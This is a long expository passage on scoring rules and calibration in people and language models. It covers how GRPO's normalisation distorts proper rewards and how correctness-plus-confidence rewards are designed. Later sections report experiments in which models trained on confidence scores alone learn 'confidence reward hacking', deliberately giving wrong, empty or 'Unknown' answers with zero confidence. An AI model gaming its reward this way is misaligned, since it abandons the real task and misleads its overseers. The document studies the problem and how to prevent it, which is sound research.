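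The control also fails if a person doesn't believe the probability she hears or can't work it out. Danz and colleagues asked for further reports after students had seen balls drawn from the chosen urn. Unless the draws revealed the urn for certain, only 6.9% of these reports equaled the correct probability. A wrong report might have come from shading or from bad arithmetic, so they could no longer call it false. In Ouagadougou, subjects shaded their reports less when an event with a 25% chance was "a number from 1 to 25" than when it was a sum from 2 to 6 on two dice. Armantier and Treich think the harder problems felt more ambiguous to subjects. Whatever the cause, the result supports the objection that a conversion table built from one kind of event may not fit another.

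In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020), people bid in an auction against an opponent whose bids were equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. The subjects knew this, but they reported that bids near the middle were more likely. Some may have believed what they reported.

### From paid people to trained models

An experimenter can give a language model a probability in the prompt. If the experimenter states that red has 8 chances in 10 and asks for the probability of red, an answer of 70% is a distortion by the same standard as in Pittsburgh. This tests how the model turns a number in its input into a number in its output, but not how it would report an estimate of its own, such as the chance that a program it has just written contains a flaw. The experimenter did not supply that estimate and could not recover it by testing the program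 many times, which would show only how often the program fails.

A student may also treat an urn differently from her own chance of winning a tournament, but researchers have some evidence about how people's behavior carries over from one to the other. Information about the payment moved reports toward the center for both urns and tournament ranks, and the students could explain afterwards why they had chosen a safe report. It is unclear whether a model has a credence that it could report or distort, so even a perfect score on the urn problem would not resolve the main uncertainty.

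The effect sizes in these experiments were measured in paid participants during laboratory sessions of about an hour. Offerman and Palley's divisor of 3.7, for instance, comes from estimates of how strongly people react to losing money. A model receives no payment, though one trained on human writing might imitate human caution when a prompt describes a payment.

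## Training experiments that change the rule or the optimizer

Language models start their training under a strictly proper rule. During pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the logarithmic rule scores the probability it gave to the word that followed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the pre-trained GPT-4 with a version trained further, including with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers of the kind that people prefer. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the pre-trained model's probabilities for the answers A to D closely matched how often those answers were correct. The later training made the match much worse.

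### Calibration before and after later training

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found the same pattern in more than 650 tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model the same question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers were "Paris", the confidence was 0.7. Pre-trained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Models trained further after pre-training were often overconfident.

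Their explanation extends the idea of Błasiok and colleagues that good training leaves few easy improvements. Suppose a pre-trained model's most common answer makes up 70% of its sampled answers but is right only 60% of the time. Training should already have made that answer a little less likely. But the model can make this change only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers would be distributed. This condition fails when a model reasons step by step through a math problem, because it can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. In those tests, the pre-trained models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the sample.

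The training objective also affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first had only pre-training, which uses the logarithmic rule, and the second had also learned to imitate example answers under the same rule. Both were better calibrated than the third, which had further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with an objective that isn't a proper score.

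The simplest example of lost calibration comes from rewarding only correct answers. If answer A is right 70% of the time on some type of question and answer B is right the rest of the time, this reward works like the linear rule. Training pushes the model's probability of answering A toward 1, so that probability no longer indicates how often A is right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained on math problems using GRPO with such a reward, its reasoning became more accurate, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its calibration error on a competition exam rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that GRPO improves accuracy more than imitation training does but leaves models overconfident. It adds that the original models' sampled answers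 hardly varied in confidence, so reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated answers to favor.

All these confidences come from a model's probabilities for its own words. A model can also print its confidence as a number, which is a separate output, and some recent models' printed confidences are fairly well calibrated despite extensive later training. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the ECE of stated confidence was 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models on 15 tasks. The median ECE was between 0.066 and 0.075 for three Claude models (Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5) and above 0.157 for each of the other 16.

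Other tests found worse results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. On 123 such answers in one condition, its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that models with later training are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from a user.

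These studies compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides the reward. To learn how the reward and the training algorithm affect a model, researchers have to vary them while holding the rest of training fixed.

### How GRPO's division distorts a proper reward

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group of sampled answers, which can undo the incentive of a strictly proper rule. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like today, the reward is the Brier score, and the model samples eight answers, four reporting 0.7 and four reporting 0.9.

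1. The algorithm scores each report. If it rains, 0.7 scores −0.09 and 0.9 scores −0.01. If it stays dry, they score −0.49 and −0.81.
2. It subtracts the group's average. If it rains, this leaves −0.04 for 0.7 and +0.04 for 0.9. If it stays dry, it leaves +0.16 and −0.16.
3. It divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.04 if it rains and 0.16 if it stays dry. The results are now −1 and +1 for rain, and +1 and −1 for dry weather.
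4. It makes reports with positive results more likely and reports with negative results less likely, in proportion to their size.

Without the third step, a report of 0.9 averages 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training makes it less likely. With the third step, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes it more likely. The Brier score gives 0.9 a large penalty on dry days and a small gain on wet days, and the division makes the two equal in size.

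Ye and colleagues derive the general effect for any number of outcomes. Let p(k) be the probability of outcome k, and let s(k) be the standard deviation that the scores of the model's reports would have if k happened. In the limit of very large groups, the update favors the report that would be best if the probabilities were

p(k)/s(k), rescaled to add up to 1

In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to s(k) to avoid dividing by zero. If p = 0.7 for rain and the spreads are 1 for rain and 2 for dry weather, dividing each probability by its spread gives 0.7 and 0.15. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a target of 0.7/0.85 = 0.82 for rain. In the example with reports of 0.7 and 0.9, the spreads are 0.04 and 0.16 and the target is 0.90.

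Subtracting the average doesn't cause this harm, because it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers in a group, and leaves its direction unchanged.

The distortion feeds on itself. When the reports cluster closely around some value r, the spreads follow from the rates at which the two scores change, (1 − r)G″(r) for rain and r·G″(r) for dry weather, where G is once more the convex function behind the rule. Their ratio is r/(1 − r), so

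target odds = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r)

If the reports cluster around the true probability of 0.7, the target odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which is a target of 0.84. Once they cluster around 0.84, the target is 0.93. For any event with a probability above one half, the target is always above the current reports, so the reports rise to the top of the scale. They fall to the bottom if the probability is below one half.

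G″ no longer appears in the formula, so every smooth strictly proper rule has the same problem when the reports are close together. Dividing by the spread turns each reward into the number of standard deviations the report is above the group's average if it rains, and the negative of that number if it stays dry. The expected reward then changes with the report at the rate p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, as it does under the linear rule.

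The distortion starts only when the model's reports gather on one side of one half. If they are spread evenly over the whole scale, the two spreads are equal and the target is correct. The target also changes whenever the policy does, so the algorithm isn't optimizing any single wrong objective. With three or more outcomes, the division can flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes instead of exaggerating it. Ye and colleagues prove that the division sharpens the forecast if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads.

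The resulting reports look like a risk-seeking forecaster's only because of a division in the training code.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified the problem for events with two outcomes and tested it in two settings. The first was a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a "yes". A table of adjustable weights stood in for the language model and gave one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real experiments in which biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene at a time. For each gene, the model gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning it down would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The model was trained on some genes and tested on others.

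The reward in both settings was the logarithmic score. Besides the two versions of GRPO, Bereket and Leskovec tried the reinforcement learning algorithms RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by the spread.

| Training algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
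| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO trained the table to print 0.99 for every category with a true chance above one half and 0.01 for every other category, as the formula for the target odds predicts. The reward was the logarithmic score. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these answers average about −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 from printing 0.5 for every question.

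Accuracy does not reveal this failure because it depends only on whether a report is above or below one half. In the gene experiment, an engineer tracking the average reward would have seen the failure, because the reward on validation questions began to drop early in training. Limiting how far one update can move the policy, another common feature of these algorithms, had almost no effect on calibration in the simulation.

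The comparison is strong evidence about the cause, because the two versions of GRPO differ only in the division and the true probabilities in the simulation are known. The gene experiment shows that the effect also occurs in a real language model, though the model is fairly small and the experiment used only four sampled answers per question.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters). The model searched dated news articles and then forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket, many of which had more than two possible outcomes. The researchers trained it with and without the division under two rewards, the Brier score and a floored logarithmic score, and evaluated 3,188 forecasts from each version. The Brier scores below sum the squared errors for all outcomes, as in Brier's original version, but with the sign reversed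 so that higher is better.

| Reward | Division | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | −0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | −0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | yes | −0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | no | −0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Before any of this training, the model scored −0.731 in the main evaluation on the same events, and a forecast giving every outcome equal probability scored −0.771. With the division, training on a strictly proper score therefore left the model with a worse Brier score than it started with.

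Roughly half of the 0.090 difference between the first two rows comes from the 121 unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score. The two versions trained on the logarithmic score had about equally few unusable forecasts, so their difference of 0.092 comes almost entirely from the probabilities. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were usable in both versions, the division still made the scores significantly worse under both rewards, but it didn't significantly change how often the model's top-ranked outcome occurred. The division mostly damaged calibration and did much less harm to the model's ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

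For their finished system, AlphaBet, they used the Brier reward without the division and had the model forecast each event on several dates before its outcome was known. This raised the Brier score from −0.731 to −0.626 and accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. With training on only one date per event, the Brier score was −0.668. On questions from the FutureX benchmark, the score rose from −0.612 to −0.528.

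Many researchers still divide rewards by the group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues describe this as part of the usual method for training models to state their confidence in their own answers. The formula for the target doesn't carry over directly to that case, because one group can contain both right and wrong answers, and their rewards are all divided by the same standard deviation. In forecasting, the whole group shares one outcome.

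### Five strictly proper rules on the same model

Removing the division restores the incentive of the scoring rule, but different strictly proper rules can still train different forecasters. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. One question was whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The model received summaries of news articles from before the forecast date, reasoned in text and printed a probability. Five copies trained using GRPO without the division, with the same data, number of steps and settings, but each had a different rule as its reward.

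The five rules were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules and two from the family that Buja and colleagues built from weights, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) concentrates it around one half. The difference is large near the ends of the scale. For example, a reporter who has a credence of 0.05 but reports 0.15 loses about a hundredth as much under Beta(8,8) as under a Brier score with the same total weight.

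| Reward | Logarithmic score | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.513 | −0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | −0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | −0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | −0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | −0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No further training | −0.559 | −0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

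AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. It measures how well the reports rank events, not their calibration. The event happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always reported 0.285 would have a Brier score of −0.204.

Every trained copy improved on the original model. The copies trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores each did best on their own score, though by small margins. The copy trained on Beta(8,8) stayed almost as badly calibrated as the original. This is consistent with Beta(8,8) barely penalizing errors near 0 and 1, since most of the events didn't happen and many deserved low probabilities.

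Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each copy's improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to report probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in the reports that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the variation that doesn't. The table gives the estimated improvement from each part as a percentage of the original model's Brier penalty, with negative numbers where the copy got worse.

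| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the general level of the probabilities. The logarithmic and Brier copies earned nearly the same Brier score, the first by giving steadier reports and the second by giving reports that varied more with the outcomes. A client who can average several forecasts for each question can remove much of the noise, so she would benefit more from the Brier copy, but a client who must act on a single forecast might prefer the logarithmic copy.

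Many of these differences may be due to chance, because the main comparison trained only one copy per rule, and random sampling during training makes even copies trained on the same rule differ. Turtel and colleagues checked this by training three more copies with each of the logarithmic and Brier rewards. The ECEs were 0.034, 0.031 and 0.063 for the logarithmic reward, and 0.073, 0.059 and 0.065 for the Brier reward. The three logarithmic copies differed more in ECE than the first four rules did in the main comparison. The average Brier score was now slightly better for the logarithmic copies, and the average AUC was the same for both. The Brier copies were again more informative and noisier. This pattern and the poor calibration of the Beta(8,8) copy are the most convincing differences between the rules, though the evidence on Beta(8,8) comes from a single training run.

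Three features of the setup make it harder to attribute the differences between the copies to the rules themselves. The researchers clipped all reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, which weakens the logarithmic rule's penalties where they differ most from those of the other rules. The average amount of text the copies wrote before their forecasts also ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens, so the rule may have affected the forecasts partly by changing how long the model reasoned. Finally, training ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so it stopped before using every training question once if each batch contained 32 questions. The researchers also didn't tune the settings for each rule. With longer training or better settings, the copies might have become more alike.

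Even so, differences between the copies don't contradict the theorem on strictly proper rules, because the theorem doesn't cover how quickly training approaches the best report or which errors remain when training stops.

### Outcomes as the only check on the reports

In all these experiments, the researchers compared reports with outcomes or known chances, and none of them observed a credence. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, a table of weights reached an ECE of 0.002 without having any credences. When standard GRPO made the same table "overconfident", its reports were more extreme than the true chances, but it had no credence for them to overstate.

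A language model might have a credence. The AlphaBet experiments come closest to showing where its forecasts improve. Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's lost score into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding all the available evidence. The reporting gap is the loss from misreporting, D(p, r), where p is the best possible forecast from the evidence the model found. To estimate the improvement in each, they gave several models the articles that the original and trained models had found.

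Articles found by the trained model improved every reader's Brier score, by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the trained model outscored the original by 0.058 to 0.060. It was also ahead by 0.035 when neither had any articles, so part of its advantage doesn't depend on reading the evidence better. It may have learned how often such events happen, or learned to report less extreme probabilities.

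The "reporting gap" compares a model's report with p, the best forecast from the evidence, which may differ from anything the model believes. A gap therefore doesn't necessarily indicate insincerity. It can arise because the model misjudges the evidence and honestly reports its estimate, or because it judges the evidence perfectly and reports something else. Training can close the gap in either case, and the scores would improve in the same way.

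The same uncertainty applies to the model that became poorly calibrated under standard GRPO. In the gene experiment, Qwen3-4B printed extreme percentages but was as accurate as the well-calibrated versions and ranked the genes nearly as well (AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.72). It may still have computed moderate probabilities and learned to print extreme ones, or training may have changed the estimates themselves. Bereket and Leskovec caution that even the calibrated predictions don't necessarily reflect careful reasoning about uncertainty in the text the model writes before its answer. Researchers would need evidence from the model's internal computations or its behavior on other tasks to determine which change occurred.

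## Training experiments that reward an answer and a confidence together

A model that answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right can affect the outcome it is forecasting, because it chooses the answer. A model forecasting whether two countries will sign a ceasefire has no such control. Suppose engineers ask for the capital of Australia and reward the model only with the Brier score of its stated confidence. If the model answers "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.9, and such answers are right 90% of the time, its expected score is −0.09. If it answers "banana" with a confidence of 0, it scores 0, the highest possible score. Any model can get this score by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which is easier than finding one that is certain to be right.

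### Right-or-wrong grading and guessing

The usual reward for question answering has the opposite fault. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model whose best guess has a 1% chance of being right therefore scores 0.01 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared language models to students who guess on a hard exam. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develops the argument and finds that most popular benchmarks use this 0-or-1 grading.

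On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers are wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, having each one answer every question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it.

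They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the deduction in the question. A model with a chance p of being right then expects p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a deduction of 3 points, for example, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. When the questions stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini outperformed o4-mini.

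Such a quiz shows only whether the model's chance of being right exceeds one threshold. A stated confidence could show much more, provided the reward also favors good answers.

### Correctness plus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the two rewards together. The model gets 1 point if its answer is right, plus the Brier score for its confidence r. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one −r². The two parts might seem to conflict, since easy predictions score well and a deliberate error is the easiest thing to predict. The proof that they don't conflict is short:

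1. Fix an answer with a chance p of being right. The point for correctness doesn't depend on r, so the best confidence is r = p, as under the Brier score alone.
2. With that confidence, the model expects p from the correctness point and −p(1 − p) from the Brier score. The total is p².
3. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

An expert who received the Brier score plus 1 for a successful plan also had an expected reward of p², for the same reason. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error, so this reward keeps the incentive to guess, but it adds an incentive to report 1% confidence in that guess.

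Other combinations can reward a deliberate wrong answer more than an honest attempt. If the Brier score counts double, the best expected reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. With the logarithmic score instead, it is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A deliberate wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0 in both cases, which is higher than the expected reward for an honest attempt at any question below the threshold.

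| Best expected reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Brier only | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

### The general condition

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls deliberate errors of this kind "confidence reward hacking" and works out which rewards create an incentive for them. Its analysis covers any pair of functions, one giving the reward for a right answer at each confidence and the other the reward for a wrong answer.

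Their condition follows from the curve G. Let S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) be the whole reward for a right and a wrong answer at confidence r, including any credit for correctness. If this reward is proper, G(p) is the highest expected reward for an answer with a chance p of being right. The model can lower that chance by giving nonsense some of the time, but it can't raise it above that of its best answer. So answering badly never increases the expected reward if G never falls as p rises. Because G is convex, its slope is smallest at 0, where it equals S(0, 1) − S(0, 0). A proper reward is therefore safe from this kind of hacking exactly when, at a confidence of 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

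At a reported confidence of 0, a right answer should earn at least as much as a wrong one. Correctness plus the Brier score just meets this requirement, since both answers earn 0. If the Brier score is doubled, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. With the logarithmic score, a right answer earns minus infinity, which no finite credit for correctness can offset. Clipping the confidence makes a finite credit sufficient, but the credit must be large. If the lowest confidence that counts is 0.001, a right answer must be worth at least ln 999, or about 6.9 points.

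The condition can also be explained with tickets, which now pay 1 if the model's answer is right. With the Brier score's tickets, a model that states a confidence of r makes a profit of 1 − (1 − r)² on a right answer and a loss of r² on a wrong one. This profit or loss equals the correctness-plus-Brier reward, so a model that reports 0 buys no tickets and earns nothing. The Brier score alone is the same profit or loss minus a fee of 1 whenever the answer is right. The point for correctness cancels that fee. Doubling the Brier score doubles the fee, so one point no longer covers it.

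A ticket priced at t gains 1 − t for a right answer and loses t for a wrong one, so it is also Kalai and colleagues' quiz on a different scale. Building on earlier work, Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting the condition is a weighted combination of such quizzes, plus fixed amounts that are at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

### How well the combined reward works

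Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence it needed. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The last three columns of the table show averages over six question sets not used in training.

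| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

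The 0.9-point difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error, so training for honest confidences seems to have lowered accuracy little or not at all. The model trained only on correctness gave nearly every answer a confidence between 85% and 100%. Its AUC of 0.50 means that these confidences were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

One SimpleQA question asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. Both trained models gave a wrong name. The model trained on correctness alone gave a confidence of 100%. The model trained on the combined reward wrote that it didn't recognize the person it had named, then gave a confidence of 25%.

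The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the new reward. When the model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The improvement was smaller in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with the combined reward and 0.36 with correctness alone.

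Results on unfamiliar questions were much weaker than on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, the model trained on the combined reward got 12% of answers right and had an ECE of 0.34. With so few right answers, an error that large must come mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, which has easy multiple-choice questions, it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30, which must come mostly from underconfidence. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 there, because a model that is always nearly certain looks well calibrated on questions it nearly always gets right. The model trained on the combined reward seems to have kept its confidence too close to its moderate success rate in training, where it often lacked the evidence.

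### When models choose to be wrong

Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained on correctness and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned a perfect Brier score and an ECE of 0.

Tan and colleagues tested a wider range of rewards on models with a few billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with each reward. The modified HotpotQA again lacks some of the paragraphs, and DeepMath is a set of hard mathematics problems.

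| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 65.7% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 65.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% |
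| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 65.4% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier score reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic score reduced them more at every level of difficulty, as expected from its higher threshold. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Selective losses like these are easy to miss because overall accuracy can still rise during training if the model improves on the questions it keeps attempting.

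The logarithmic reward with a weight of 0.19 did no harm. Tan and colleagues chose this weight, 1/ln 202, to suit their scale, where the lowest confidence counted as 1/202. At that confidence a right answer still earns slightly more than a wrong one, so the condition holds for every confidence the model can state.

The thresholds show which rewards are risky, but they don't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. On hard questions from BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the model got 32.3% right after training on correctness alone and 31.9% right after training with the Brier score doubled, although most of these questions should have been below the threshold. Damani and colleagues also trained on HotpotQA with the full logarithmic score, and accuracy fell only to 59.5%.

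Part of the reason may be that the model has to happen to try the trick before training can reinforce it. With the Brier score doubled, the best expected reward falls as p increases from 0 to 1/4, then rises. A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore loses reward by answering slightly worse, and gains only by giving up completely. Damani and colleagues' simplest experiment fits this explanation. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt mentioned that it could answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was unsure. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model soon gave that answer to nearly every question and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% when trained with the Brier score.

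A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model is hacking its reward. When trained with one of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards, the model answered only 33.1% of easy DeepMath questions correctly, compared with 53.1% when it was rewarded for correctness alone. The answers of "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 are better evidence of hacking.

Engineers may or may not want a model to abstain. Saying "Unknown" whenever the chance of being right is below one half is the best strategy on Kalai and colleagues' quiz with a 1-point deduction, and some users would prefer that to a guess with a 40% chance of being right. But engineers who want an answer to every question, labeled with a confidence, would lose these less likely guesses. Damani and colleagues add that a model that has learned to abstain may stop attempting hard questions and so stop improving on them. When they trained a model with half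 a point for abstaining and later told it never to abstain, its confidences on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.31.

### Safe rewards that lean toward high or low confidence

All strictly proper rewards that meet the condition have the same best answer and confidence, but they differ in how heavily they penalize each error. Tan and colleagues ordered several of them from lenient toward overconfidence to lenient toward underconfidence, with correctness plus Brier in the middle.

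The reward at one end is r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the stated confidence. This is the flood rule turned around and raised by 1, so its tickets are densest near a price of 1. If the model has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.9 lowers its expected reward by 0.130, and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. A reward called Overconfidence-1000, whose tickets are densest near 0, is near the other end. Under it, the same two errors lower expected reward by 0.004 and 0.006. Correctness alone is at the far end because it never penalizes high confidence.

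Models trained on rewards more lenient toward overconfidence were generally more overconfident. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence and Overconfidence-1000 slightly less, while on BigMath both the Brier reward and the reward least lenient toward overconfidence left the model well calibrated. The one exception was a model that often broke the required format on DeepMath. As with Turtel and colleagues' five rules, the strictly proper rewards produce different results only because the models fall short of maximizing expected reward. The asymmetry may not fully explain these differences, because Overconfidence-1000 also penalizes every error so weakly that training puts little pressure on a model to stop habitually stating high confidences.

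### Training the confidence but not the answer

Engineers can also prevent deliberate errors by training only the model's confidence, not its answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model write its answer first, treated that answer as fixed, and applied the reward, a clipped logarithmic score, only to the confidence that followed. The reward doesn't have to include credit for correctness, because the training never reinforces choosing a worse answer.

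They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Four other models also improved by varying amounts without losing much accuracy. The ECE of Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, fell from 0.533 to 0.148. On medical exam questions that the Llama model hadn't trained on, its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE didn't improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although its confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

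Damani and colleagues tried a similar method with the Brier score on their correctness-trained model. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%. The ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained the answer and the confidence together. They suggest that a model already trained on correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other.

### What the confidence predicts

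These models learn to predict whether the grader will accept their answer. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, a model was asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas and answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. The answer key had "Lithuanian-born French" and the grader required an exact match, so "French" counted as wrong. A model that assigned a high probability to Sernas being French, but a low probability to the key having just "French", would earn the highest expected reward by stating a low confidence. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that grading errors can affect the confidences.

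Training also rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches how often similar answers were right, and this number may differ from the probability that guides the model's other behavior. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found some evidence that the model had an internal estimate before this training. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the Llama model's internal activations whether its answers were right. Without any change to the model, the probe reached an ECE of 0.019 and an AUC of 0.82 on TriviaQA. The activations therefore already carried much of the information needed to judge the answers, and training may largely have taught the model to express that information as a number. But the probe also had to learn from graded answers, and its results don't show whether the model used the information as a credence.

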